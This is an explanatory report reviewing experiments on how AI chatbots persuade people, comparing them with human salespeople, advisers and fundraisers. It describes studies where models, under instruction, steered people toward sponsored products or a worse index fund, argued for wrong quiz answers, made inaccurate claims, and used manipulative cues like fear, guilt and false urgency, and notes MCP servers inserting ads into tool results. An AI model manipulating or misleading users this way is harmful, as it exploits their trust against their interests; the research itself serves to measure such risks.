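Putting a product first, one of the oldest techniques in choice architecture, had little effect on the e-book readers, possibly because they saw only five books at a time and could easily swipe past the first. Position could matter more in a long list, or in a spoken conversation where people have to remember the options. It also has more effect on software that shops for people. The MIT Media Lab tested 17 LLM agents in a simulated web shop and found that the order of products strongly affected their choices, as did ratings, prices and nudges.

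Choosing which products to mention is a separate and possibly stronger technique. A phone company's assistant, for example, could leave out Basic entirely. Salvi and colleagues kept the share of sponsored books at one in five in every version, so their results don't measure the effect of this technique. Zac and Gal's results suggest that the choice of products matters, since the chatbots recommended different brands from those that search put first.

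The persuasion that a chatbot adds seems to come from selective description. A web page can also praise one product and neglect another, but a chatbot can first find out what the shopper likes and then explain why the sponsored product fits. If uneven description causes most of the steering, making the assistant describe every option in the same way should reduce it. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports results that fit this prediction. An earlier study by Wu and others had found that most of 23 models, when gently prompted to favour a sponsor, recommended a flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. In the newer tests, the most effective short request from the user cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 in ten open models and to zero in two OpenAI models. These tests measured what the models recommended, not what people bought.

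The 61% is unlikely to apply to every purchase. The e-book readers chose a cheap product that they didn't have to pay for, in a single session, and the researchers had asked them not to look up the books elsewhere. Someone choosing a two-year phone contract has more reason to check, and can compare prices on another site. There is also more room to persuade people about novels, which are a matter of taste, than about a monthly bill. However, *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) found that a chatbot could steer people towards an index fund that was strictly worse than the alternative.

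Other limits could make the figure too low. Real advertisers would pay to promote books to people who already like the genre, but here the sponsored book was chosen at random from the search results. All five models have newer versions, which may be more persuasive. None of the three shopping experiments included a human salesperson, so they can't show whether a good bookseller would have done as well.

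### Advertising in chat assistants in late 2026

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. At the end of August, they were earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports that by 21 October the advertisements were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* puts the number of countries at 83.

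Google shows advertisements in its AI Overviews and AI Mode, according to Southern's *Ads In Google AI Answers Concentrate In Apparel & Electronics* (2026), and Microsoft has introduced them in Copilot, according to *Tracking Conversations* (2026). But Anthropic has promised to keep Claude free of advertisements and says advertisers won't influence Claude's answers, according to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026).

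ChatGPT's advertisements are closer to the neutral chat in the bookshop than to the persuasive one. OpenAI says in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) that it labels them, keeps them visually separate from the answer and doesn't let them influence it. Only adults on the free and cheapest paid plans see them. The conversation helps determine which advertisement appears. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, describes a language model that works out over several turns what the user is looking for. But if OpenAI's account is accurate, the assistant doesn't argue for the product, so the 61% is not an estimate of how well these advertisements work.

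Advertisements are harder to separate from answers when they reach the model through other software. *Ads for Agents* (2026) examines MCP servers, programs that connect a model to outside tools and data. Some of these servers insert advertisements into the results they return, so the model reads them before writing its answer. Earlier research cited in the paper found that a "Sponsored" label makes an AI agent less likely to choose a product, whereas Salvi and colleagues didn't detect a clear effect of labels on people.

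A shop's own assistant raises a different problem, because the shop writes its instructions and earns money from the sale. Such assistants are already common. *Sorry, mom. The shopping bots suggested a bathrobe for Christmas* (Soper and Day, 2025) describes Amazon's Rufus and a Google feature that can complete a purchase. *AI shopping agents tend to push pricier sponsored options* (2026), from the trade blog Shopifreaks, reports that by June 2026 people could also buy things inside chats with ChatGPT, Perplexity, Gap and Walmart. None of this shows that these assistants favour the products that earn their owners the most. But a shop could make its assistant do so with much the same instruction as the bookshop experiment used, and customers would have no sponsored label to look for.

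## Machines and humans compared as persuaders

When a phone company replaces its salespeople with a chatbot, customers may react differently because the chatbot writes different messages or because they know or suspect that a machine is writing. The first is a message effect, and the second, which depends on who people think is writing, is a source effect.

Suppose the company could test every combination, and counted how many customers bought the Unlimited plan.

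| Who writes | Customers believe it is a person | Customers believe it is a machine |
|---|---|---|
| Salesperson | 50% | 44% |
| Chatbot | 58% | 52% |

In these invented figures, the chatbot's messages sell 8 points better than the salesperson's, but sales fall 6 points when customers believe a machine is writing. A company that compared only its salespeople introduced as people with its chatbot introduced as a chatbot would find a 2-point difference. It might wrongly conclude that the two write equally well and that customers don't care which one they get.

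Researchers measure the message effect by having people and machines persuade without revealing which is which. They measure the source effect by keeping the messages the same and changing only what people believe about the sender. An experiment that labels both sides honestly measures the combined effect. A company that has to tell customers they are talking to a machine needs to know the combined effect, but this kind of experiment doesn't show how much of it comes from the message and how much from the source.

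### Advice about two index funds

Greubel and colleagues labelled their advisers honestly in an experiment where a chatbot could steer people towards an inferior index fund. In the main part of the experiment, 2,100 investors received 100 units of play money in each of six periods and decided how much to put into an index fund. They then chose between two funds that tracked the same index. Fund A charged 2 units on every payment and 9% of the final value, while Fund B charged 6 units on every payment and 3% of the final value.

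| Payment per period | Left after fees in A | Left after fees in B | Better fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | (50 − 2) × 0.91 = 43.68 | (50 − 6) × 0.97 = 42.68 | A |
| 100 | (100 − 2) × 0.91 = 89.18 | (100 − 6) × 0.97 = 91.18 | B |

Growth in the index multiplies both amounts by the same number, so the fund that is ahead in this table stays ahead whatever the market does. Economists say this fund dominates the other. The funds tie at a payment of 66.7, so A is better for anyone who pays in 66 or less and B is better for anyone who pays in 67 or more. Investors set their payment before they saw the exact fees, so every later choice was either right or wrong, regardless of the investor's taste for risk.

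One group of investors chose a fund without advice. Others chatted with an adviser based on GPT-5 mini, which had instructions to promote one fund, picked at random. In one version, the chatbot was simply an AI adviser. In another, it belonged to the investor's bank, and investors knew that a participant playing the bank could earn a bonus depending on the investor's choice. A further group talked to other participants, who earned £2.50 if the investor picked the fund they had to promote. Investors knew about this bonus too, but not which fund would trigger it.

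Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better fund. The table shows how many did so with each adviser, including a smaller group of people who said they worked as financial advisers.

| Adviser | Correct choices when promoting the better fund | Correct choices when promoting the worse fund | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% | 52.8 points |
| Bank's chatbot | 90.0% | 35.2% | 54.8 points |
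| Lay adviser | 80.1% | 48.8% | 31.3 points |
| Financial adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% | 43.8 points |

The neutral chatbot raised the share of correct choices by 23.6 percentage points when it promoted the better fund and cut it by 29.3 points when it promoted the worse one. The bank's chatbot moved investors 9.9 points further than lay advisers towards the better fund and 13.6 points further towards the worse one. The bank's financial interest made no detectable difference to the chatbot's influence, but the estimate for the worse fund has a standard error of 4 points, so the bank label could have protected a few investors in every hundred without it showing in the results.

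No complete and accurate argument could favour the worse fund, so an adviser who sold it must have misled the investor or exploited their trust. An adviser could do this without saying anything false. For example, when promoting A to someone who pays in 100, they could truthfully say that A's commission is a third of B's and omit the fee charged at the end. That would be emphasis framing, but the experiment doesn't measure how much of the steering came from such omissions and how much from false claims.

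The chatbot's advantage may come partly from being better at arithmetic. When Greubel and colleagues asked GPT-5 mini which fund was better, it was right in 99% of 1,000 cases. Lay advisers presumably found the calculations about as hard as the investors did, and arguing well for a fund is difficult without understanding its fees.

Investors also had little reason to check the advice. At the index's expected growth, choosing the worse fund cost less than 9 pence on average, whatever the payment. Someone who found the fees confusing could sensibly follow the adviser. The results may not carry over to a pension, where the same mistake could cost thousands of pounds.

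The comparison with human advisers has another weakness. Greubel and colleagues randomised which fund each adviser promoted, but they tested the different kinds of adviser one after another, in April and May 2026, and the groups of investors differed in some characteristics. After adjusting for these differences, the chatbot still led lay advisers by 9.9 and 14.9 points, so the differences probably don't explain its lead.

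The chatbots' lead over finance professionals is much less certain. Only 200 investors talked to the professionals, and Greubel and colleagues call this part exploratory. The gap is 53.8 points for the two chatbots combined and 43.8 for the professionals. By the usual formula, the 95% confidence interval for the 10-point difference is about −3 to 23, so the professionals may be just as persuasive.

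Greubel and colleagues also question whether financial literacy protects people from biased advice. Among investors who paid in 67 or more, 88% chose the better fund, Fund B, without advice, but only about 48% did so when a chatbot promoted the worse one. These investors scored higher on financial literacy, but many may have been right by luck, since 72% of those who paid in less also chose Fund B, which was the worse fund for them. Both groups may have followed a rule of thumb, such as picking the fund with the lower management fee, and a chatbot can talk people out of a rule they don't fully understand.

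### Whether better arguments explain the chatbot's lead

Greubel and colleagues searched the transcripts for an explanation of the chatbots' lead, comparing the two chatbots as one group with the two kinds of human adviser as another. Investors sent about the same number of messages to each group, usually just one. The chatbots mentioned fees in 91% of conversations and the human advisers in 81%, but accounting for the types of argument hardly changed the chatbots' lead. Accounting for tone, readability and other features of style made it slightly larger.

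GPT-5 mini then rated how persuasive each adviser had been, from 1 to 9, without being told whether the adviser was a person. The chatbots averaged 6.2 and the people 4.7. Each additional rating point was associated with an increase of 6.6 percentage points in the chance that the investor chose the promoted fund. The difference in ratings therefore corresponds to about 10 points of the chatbots' 12.2-point lead. Once the analysis included the ratings, the remaining lead was 2.2 points and no longer significant. When it also included the measures of style, a significant lead of 6.3 points remained.

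This is weak evidence that better arguments explain the lead. GPT-5 mini was rating its own advice and may favour its own style. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave similar results, which reduces this concern, although the two models may share the same preferences. The raters also saw the investors' replies. Their prompt included an instruction to ignore any sign of agreement, but they may still have found a conversation more persuasive when the investor sounded convinced. Even a perfect rating wouldn't show why the advice worked, because a clear calculation, a confident tone and a clever omission could all raise the rating.

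Greubel and colleagues acknowledge that a source effect is another possible explanation. They cite a 2025 study by Merkle in which people were more likely to follow investment recommendations from ChatGPT than from a financial professional. If investors think machines are better at calculations, the chatbot could have been more persuasive even with identical messages.

### Persuaders who don't reveal what they are

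Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) came closer to isolating the message effect in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. They gave 888 people a quiz of ten two-choice questions, and 180 of the participants took it alone. The rest chatted about each question with either another participant or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and knew only that their partner could be a person or an AI and might not be helpful.

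For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they argued for, and quiz takers earned money for being right, so both had a reason to make an effort.

| Persuader | Correct answers when arguing for the right one | Correct answers when arguing for the wrong one |
|---|---|---|
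| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Person | 78.0% | 62.4% |

People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right. Claude's arguments for wrong answers lowered scores by 15.1 percentage points, about twice as much as the human persuaders' arguments did (7.8 points). Claude had a smaller advantage when it argued for right answers, but scores also had less room to rise than to fall.

Liu and colleagues put more weight on compliance, meaning how often quiz takers chose the answer their partner argued for. Overall, compliance was 67.5% with Claude and 59.9% with human persuaders. When the partner argued for a wrong answer, it was 45.7% with Claude and 35.4% with humans. Compliance overstates persuasion, because someone who already knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia still counts as complying with a partner who argues for Canberra. The paper's figures are also not fully consistent.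 When the partner argues for the right answer, compliance and accuracy should be equal, but the paper reports 88.6% compliance and 82.4% accuracy with Claude. Claude beats the human persuaders on both measures, so the discrepancy doesn't change the main conclusion.

Claude started the quiz about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders, but its lead shrank by about one point with each question, mainly when it argued for wrong answers. Quiz takers who had confidently rejected one of its false arguments also complied less afterwards (60.5% against 72.6%), which didn't happen with human partners. Liu and colleagues suggest that people learned to distrust Claude after spotting its false arguments. A company's chatbot might lose a returning customer's trust in the same way if it recommends the wrong plan.

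The advantage also depends on the model. In a follow-up, DeepSeek v3 was more persuasive than people when it argued for wrong answers, but the overall difference was not significant (62.6% against 59.3%). This comparison is less reliable because the human figures came from the earlier experiment.

Liu and colleagues think Claude may have been more persuasive partly because it expressed more conviction, using more words like "absolutely" and "completely". In their analysis, such words account for only about 1.5 percentage points of Claude's lead in compliance. They didn't vary the wording separately. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports that its AI persuaders were more persuasive than people while using fewer of these words.

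That paper also compares machines with stronger human persuaders. Besides experiments on political opinions, it describes one in which people had a typed conversation and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Some talked to Claude Opus 4.6 and others to one of 18 professional fundraisers, whose firm had raised money for the charity for seven years. The researchers didn't tell participants which they were talking to. Compared with a chat about an unrelated topic, the fundraisers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude by 21.3 pence.

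This is the best evidence that a machine's messages can outperform a professional's, since the fundraisers knew the cause well and people gave up real money. But the fundraisers had to type, and the software stopped them from pasting in prepared text, so the result doesn't show who would raise more in door-to-door fundraising. When the researchers gave people a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, an earlier conversation with either Claude or a fundraiser had no detectable effect on how much they donated.

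Withholding the label doesn't completely remove source effects, because people can guess. In the quiz experiment, Claude wrote an average of 70 words per question and the human persuaders wrote 14, so many quiz takers probably realised whether their partner was a machine or a person. If they expected a machine to be better at trivia, some of Claude's advantage came from that belief. Researchers could reduce this problem by asking people who they thought their partner was, but those answers are hard to interpret, as an earlier donation experiment shows.

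### A chatbot called Jessie

In *Effects of Persuasive Dialogues*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested source effects with a chatbot that made its appeals with sentences from the charity conversations Wang and colleagues had collected. The 790 participants saw either "Jessie" or "Jessie (bot)", assigned at random, in front of every message.

They also varied the chatbot's opening questions. It asked personal questions (such as "Do you have kids?"), non-personal ones (such as whether the person had heard of Save the Children), both, or neither. It then asked people to donate some of their $2 payment. At the end, people entered their donation privately and said whether they thought Jessie was a human or a chatbot.

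Overall, 45% donated, compared with 54% in the original conversations between people. The chatbot was clumsier than a human persuader and the participants were different, so this gap doesn't measure a source effect.

Showing people the label "Jessie (bot)" instead of "Jessie" had no clear effect on donations in the full sample. Among those who saw "Jessie (bot)", 36.1% thought they were talking to a human, compared with 34.3% of those who saw "Jessie". Because the label hardly changed what people believed, the experiment couldn't show what happens when people learn that a machine is persuading them.

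Shi and colleagues also found that people who thought Jessie was human had about 1.55 times the odds of donating compared with those who didn't. The difference was greater when Jessie had asked personal questions. When they kept only the people whose belief matched the label, they found that the label "Jessie (bot)" lowered the odds of donating by about 40%.

Neither comparison shows that people's beliefs about whether Jessie was human affected their donations. Shi and colleagues randomly assigned the label, but not whether people believed it. Keeping only those who believed the label removed about two-thirds of the "Jessie" group and about a third of the "Jessie (bot)" group, so the remaining groups were no longer comparable. One participant decided that Jessie was a chatbot because it "wouldn't take my answer and kept asking repeatedly". A conversation like that would discourage people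 from donating whether they thought they were talking to a human or a bot. Someone who enjoyed the chat might both take Jessie for a human and give more.

People who thought Jessie was human were also more likely to donate a different amount from what they had promised. Shi and colleagues suggest that they felt pressure to appear generous in front of another person. If so, a chatbot that passes for a human may get more promises that people don't keep.

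### Bargaining with a person or with GPT-5.4

Fu and colleagues avoided the problem with Jessie's label by telling participants whether they faced a person or an AI. In a laboratory at the University of Osaka, 78 people played ten rounds of a bargaining game. A third bargained with each other and the rest with GPT-5.4. In each round, one side proposed a division of 100 points, and the other accepted or made a counteroffer. Each delay reduced what both sides would receive, and if they rejected three offers in a row, they got nothing.

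When people made the opening offer, they gave other people an average of 41.7 points and GPT-5.4 an average of 38.2. They offered an equal split to another person in 27 of 130 rounds and to GPT-5.4 in 9 of 130. The partner hadn't yet done anything in that round, so the difference probably reflects whether the partner was a person or an AI, although people may have been reacting to what earlier partners had done.

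People accepted opening offers of less than half about as often from GPT-5.4 (86.0%) as from a person (85.3%). This result may depend on the game, since Fu and colleagues cite another experiment, by Borthakur and others, in which people rejected disadvantageous offers from an AI more often than similar offers from humans.

In a third group, the points that GPT-5.4 earned could count toward another participant's payment. People in this group accepted 97.6% of its unfair offers, but their own opening offers were no more generous on average (38.3 points). Fu and colleagues suggest that people are reluctant to punish a machine if a human might lose money as a result.

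That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The researchers told participants only that their own payment might depend on an AI's earnings, so participants had to work out that their decisions could affect someone else. The comparison is between 18 rejections in one group and 3 in the other. Each group had 26 people, who made about five of these decisions each, so a few players who rejected repeatedly could account for much of the difference. The significance test treats all the decisions as independent and therefore overstates the certainty.

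The players also exchanged only numbers, so the game can't show whether people find a machine's arguments less convincing. It shows only that they treat a machine less generously when they divide money. A phone company's customers might make lower counteroffers to its chatbot than to a salesperson, even if the chatbot is better at explaining why the Unlimited plan is worth $40.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* cites earlier research in which labelling written arguments as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. In the fund experiment, investors knew they were talking to a chatbot and still followed it more than they followed people. Together, these findings suggest that any loss of persuasiveness from being a machine is usually too small to cancel out a large effect of the message itself.

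### The same nudge from a person and a machine

Only a few small studies of spoken conversation have had people and machines deliver the same nudge. The other experiments so far let persuaders choose their own arguments or gave them none, so they don't show whether a particular nudge works as well when a machine delivers it as when a person does.

In *Nudges with Conversational Agents and Social Robots*, Ali Mehenni, Kobylyanskaya and colleagues (2021) compared how well a conversational agent, a robot and a human could influence primary-school children aged 5 to 10 through indirect suggestions. Pilli and Nallur report that the agent and the robot influenced the children more than the human did. The children may have listened more closely to the robot because having one in a classroom is exciting. The researchers also designed this first experiment largely to collect audio and video recordings.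 Its results are a poor guide to how adults respond to a familiar chatbot.

*Corpus Design for Studying Linguistic Nudges in Human-Computer Spoken Interactions* (Kalashnikova, Pajak and colleagues, 2022) describes plans for a similar comparison using nudges about ecological behaviour. The pilot had 49 participants in six groups, and early results suggested that a machine influenced people as much as a human did. *Linguistic Nudges and Verbal Interaction with Robots, Smart-Speakers, and Humans* (Kalashnikova, Vasilescu and Devillers, 2024) reported that people changed their opinions on more questions when they talked to a human than to a device.

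Machines were therefore more influential than humans in one of these studies, about equally influential in another and less influential in the third. The pilot's apparent tie is very weak evidence of equal influence, because its six groups had only about eight people each. With groups that small, a difference between two of them is statistically significant only if d exceeds about 1.1, well above the usual threshold for a large effect.

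Spoken comparisons are also hard to interpret because a robot, a smart speaker and a human differ in voice, face and body as well as in being a machine or a person. Even a clear result wouldn't show which of these differences mattered. Researchers can remove most of them by using a typed chat, but if the person and the machine type the same words, the comparison can only measure a source effect. To test whether a machine is as good as a person at coming up with an effective frame, researchers need to let each write their own.

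The phone company could run the simpler test with a single script, telling half of its customers that a salesperson was writing and the other half that a chatbot was. It would call Unlimited the current plan for half of each group. If the label "current plan" had an effect of h = 0.40 from a salesperson and 0.20 from a chatbot, the company would need about 780 customers in each of the four conditions, more than 3,100 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

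## Whether psychological tactics or information do the persuading

LLMs often persuade people at least as well as humans do in typed conversations, but that doesn't show how they do it. They might exploit people's biases by finding the fear, social pressure or frame that works on a particular listener. Or they might supply more relevant claims on demand than most people could recall or type. For example, the phone company's assistant might sell the Unlimited plan by asking users to imagine being lost without a map, or by listing eight facts about data use and fees.

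These explanations predict different results when researchers change a chatbot's instructions.

| Change | If psychological tactics persuade people | If information persuades people |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the chatbot to use more facts | Little gain | Large gain |
| Forbid it to use facts | Little loss | Large loss |
| Give it personal details about the listener | Large gain | Little gain, unless they help it pick relevant facts |
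| Tell it to use fear, guilt or urgency | Large gain | Little gain |

Some earlier evidence favours psychological tactics. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) found that people rated AI-generated political messages as more persuasive when the messages matched their ideology, and were willing to donate slightly more to politicians who used such messages. But neither measure shows that a message changed anyone's mind.

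### Eight instructions for arguing about politics

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran three experiments (N = 76,977) with British adults and 19 LLMs between December 2024 and May 2025. People rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model that argued for one side, and rated it again. The statements covered 707 issues, and the conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

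The model received one of eight instructions, chosen at random. The simplest was only to be as persuasive as possible. The information prompt was to present plenty of high-quality facts and evidence. Four others were to tell stories, to point out that similar people agreed (a form of social proof), to draw out the person's views before arguing, or to tie the issue to the person's moral values. Of the remaining two, one supplied techniques from parliamentary debates, and the other described all the strategies and let the model choose.

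The information prompt moved opinions by 10.6 percentage points and the plain prompt by 8.3, so asking for facts made the models 27% more persuasive. The next-best prompt beat the plain one by only 1.4 points. The prompts to draw out people's views and to appeal to their moral values both did worse than the plain prompt. An appeal to moral values is a kind of emphasis framing, so this result counts against the idea that LLMs persuade mainly through frames. However, it shows only that telling a model to use this frame is less persuasive than leaving the strategy open. The model may have left out good arguments to make room for the moral appeal.

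Hackenburg and colleagues also had GPT-4o count the fact-checkable claims in each conversation, and its counts agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. Across the eight prompts, each additional claim per conversation was associated with an extra 0.30 points of persuasion. They estimate that the number of claims explains 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all their conditions, and 75% among models that AI companies had trained for release.

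The number of claims explains some gains in persuasion much better than others. In the conversations that a statistical model predicted would be most persuasive, LLMs made 22.1 claims and moved opinions by 15.9 points, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 9.4 points. At 0.30 points per claim, the extra claims would account for about 5 of the extra 6.5 points.

But the researchers also trained a reward model, which picked the reply it predicted would be most persuasive from 12 or more candidates at each turn. With open models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points while adding only 1.15 claims, which would account for about 0.35 points. Unless each claim matters far more with these models, the reward model must have picked replies that were better in some other way, such as being more relevant or more likeable in tone.

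The evidence that the number of claims causes persuasion is also indirect. The researchers randomised the prompts but didn't vary the number of claims separately, and a model told to present evidence may also write longer, more confident replies. With only eight prompts, the correlation of 0.76 between claims and persuasion is very uncertain (95% interval 0.05 to 0.99).

Giving a model personal details about the listener seems to make it only slightly more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models the person's initial opinion and reasons, and in later experiments also details such as age, gender and party. This added an average of 0.43 points, and never more than 1. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. These results don't rule out that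 adapting to the listener helps, because the models without personal details could still respond to what people wrote in the chat.

### The cost in accuracy

A version of GPT-4o with web search checked the models' claims and rated 81% of them as more accurate than inaccurate. The models were less accurate when they used more facts. With the information prompt, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, and 62% were rated accurate. With the other prompts, it made fewer than 10, and 78% were rated accurate. People who talked to it with the information prompt therefore received roughly twice as many accurate claims and at least four times as many inaccurate ones.

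In Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, David Rand, one of the researchers, suggests that a model that has to keep supplying facts eventually runs out of good ones. If so, the false claims are a by-product of supplying so many facts, and not necessarily what persuades people. To test whether false claims add to persuasion, the researchers told one model to use made-up information, and it was no more persuasive than with the ordinary information prompt. This was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Across all the conditions, conversations with more false claims were also no more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims.

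### Chatbots that campaign without facts

Taking facts away from a chatbot is a more direct test of whether information persuades than counting the chatbot's claims. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) did this with chatbots that campaigned for candidates before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. A chatbot that supported Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, according to *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026). Waldron reports that the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters by 1.5 points, while Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads* gives 2.3. In Canada and Poland, the chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points.

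When the researchers stopped the chatbots from using facts and data, the persuasive effect fell by more than half in Canada and by 78% in Poland. This is the strongest evidence that most of the effect comes from information, because the researchers controlled whether the chatbots could use it.

The result doesn't rule out framing or anchoring, though, because the ban on information also removed what chatbots need to use these techniques. A chatbot that can't cite figures can't choose between saying "90% survival rate" and "10% fatality rate", or mention a high number before a lower one. The ban may also have made the chatbots less persuasive by making them sound evasive, for example if a voter asked what a candidate had done about rents and got only vague praise.

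Lin and colleagues also analysed 27 strategies that the chatbots used. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) explains that supplying factual information was one of the strongest predictors of success, while emotional appeals and explicit calls to vote were less common and less successful. These are only associations, like those between strategies and purchases in the shopping chats. The chatbots also had instructions to be respectful and fact-based, so emotional tactics had little chance to work.

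The chatbots in this study also made factual errors, even though the researchers had told them to be truthful. In all three countries, chatbots that supported right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those that supported their opponents. Vargiu and Nai suggest that AI persuasion can exploit gaps in what the models know.

### People who resisted a debunking chatbot

Facts also fail to persuade many people. Costello and colleagues (2024) built DebunkBot, an LLM chatbot that argues against a conspiracy theory the user believes in, and found that people believed the theory less after talking to it. Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, use their own analysis of the transcripts to describe how some people resisted. This resistance mattered especially among those most invested in their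 theory.

Some of DebunkBot's users attributed human faults to it and dismissed its arguments because of them, although many people assume that a chatbot becomes more persuasive as it seems more human. One user told it, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker." Another thought it believed whatever it read and couldn't recognise nuance. A third was less willing than the chatbot to trust official government sources. Giving a user like this more facts from government reports may not make the chatbot more persuasive.

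Wardle and colleagues argue that researchers may credit a chatbot's arguments with effects that depend on how people see the chatbot. The transcripts suggest that distrust caused the resistance, but they can't show it, since people who have already decided to keep a belief may look for faults in whoever challenges it. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* gives better evidence, from an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics and was less persuasive when they perceived it as politically biased.

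Waldron describes a later experiment in which AI-written arguments weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories even when people thought a human expert had written them, so trust in machines can't fully explain DebunkBot's success either. The evidence seems to matter, as long as people don't reject its source.

### Gemini with and without instructions to manipulate

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested what happens when a chatbot is told to use fear, guilt and similar tactics. They recruited 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India and assigned them to three domains. Some gave their opinion on a public policy, some divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, and some said which of two fictional food supplements they preferred. Participants then either read cards that favoured one side or chatted with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five turns.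 Afterwards they gave their opinion again and could act on it, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus.

In both chat groups, the model had a covert goal, which was to promote one of the options. One prompt also ordered it to use manipulative cues. The other gave it only the goal, and told it not to invent misinformation or deceive people. The researchers looked for eight cues:

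- appeals to fear
- appeals to guilt
- false promises
- false urgency or scarcity
- pressure to conform
- blaming or maligning another group
- making people doubt the information around them
- making people doubt their own perception

In the policy chats, an LLM judge found at least one cue in 30.3% of responses when the model was told to manipulate and in 8.8% when it was given only the covert goal. These rates are approximate because the judge was right about 95% of the time on clear examples but only 57% of the time on difficult ones.

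The table shows how many people changed their opinions, calculated from the paper's counts. "Switched sides" covers people who initially opposed the option the cards or the model promoted. "Firmer view" covers those who were initially neutral or in favour and moved at least halfway to the end of the scale.

| Outcome | Cards | Covert goal only | Ordered to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: switched sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
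| Policy: firmer view | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Finance: switched sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: firmer view | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Health: switched sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: firmer view | 58% | 50% | 59% |

In the policy domain, the model used manipulative cues more than three times as often when ordered to manipulate as it did in the covert-goal chats, but the order made no significant difference to opinions, petitions or donations. The study could still have missed a moderate effect. For switching sides, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two prompts runs from a small decrease to an increase of nearly 10 points. Many of the covert-goal chats probably contained a cue too, which would make any effect harder to detect.

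The instruction to manipulate did help in the other two domains. It produced more firm views in both finance and health, and more switching in health. It made no significant difference to what people did with their money or whether they asked to see an adviser.

These gains don't show that the cues worked. The researchers counted cues only in the policy chats, so nobody knows how often the model used them when it discussed funds or supplements. On health, the chatbot given only a covert goal was significantly worse than the cards at making views firmer, which explains part of the gap between the prompts. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that Gemini's safety guardrails on health may have made it follow its instructions closely and become less engaging.

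Ordering the model to manipulate may simply have made it a better conversation partner on health. People rated the manipulative chatbot 3.3 out of 5 for being knowledgeable on health and the covert-goal one 2.8, while on policy the two scored almost the same (4.4 and 4.3). However, people who had changed their minds may have rated the chatbot more generously. Another possibility is that the manipulative chatbot told more lies, since the paper mentions the ban on deception only for the covert-goal prompt.

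Results in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while the UK and the US differed significantly from each other in 5 of 12. Indian participants were less likely to end up with firmer views on policy and health, but more likely to act or give up money. These comparisons combine all three groups, including people who only read cards, so they don't show that manipulation works differently in India. Indian participants may have been more willing to sign a petition or try a supplement regardless of what they had read.

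### Why a common tactic may not be an effective one

Akbulut and colleagues also checked whether particular cues were associated with people changing their minds. People were less likely to move towards the model's position in chats with appeals to fear or guilt, and more likely to in chats where the model maligned another group or made them doubt the information around them. The researchers didn't correct these results for the number of tests they ran.

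Such correlations have the same weakness as those in the charity and shopping chats, because the model's cues depend on the listener. Suppose the phone company's assistant talks to 200 users and invents a deadline only for the 100 who seem reluctant. The deadline raises the number of buyers among them from 10 to 20. Of the other 100 users, 60 buy. The company's records show a purchase rate of 20% with the deadline and 60% without it, so the tactic appears to reduce sales even though it doubled them among reluctant users.

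Counting cues therefore measures how often a model uses them, not whether they work. The count can still matter ethically, since Akbulut and colleagues treat attempted manipulation as a harm even when it fails.

Their experiment doesn't isolate framing, anchoring or defaults either. None of these is among the eight cues, and the researchers define nudging as separate from manipulation. False scarcity and pressure to conform resemble the scarcity and social proof that salespeople use, but the experiment compared whole prompts rather than individual cues. Under either prompt, Gemini could have opened with a large number or described a fund by its gains instead of its losses, and the judge wouldn't have counted either as a cue.

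### Whether choosing facts is itself a frame

The two explanations can overlap. A chatbot that presents 25 facts in favour of one side and leaves out the facts for the other is using emphasis framing. Rand similarly warns in Waldron's article that arguments built on accurate claims "can still mislead by omission".

The objection is partly right, and a small calculation shows why. Suppose the phone company's assistant knows 20 true facts of equal importance, of which ten favour Unlimited and ten favour Basic. It mentions five, all in favour of Unlimited. If it had picked five facts at random, the probability of this would be

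C(10,5) / C(20,5) = 252 / 15,504 ≈ 1.6%

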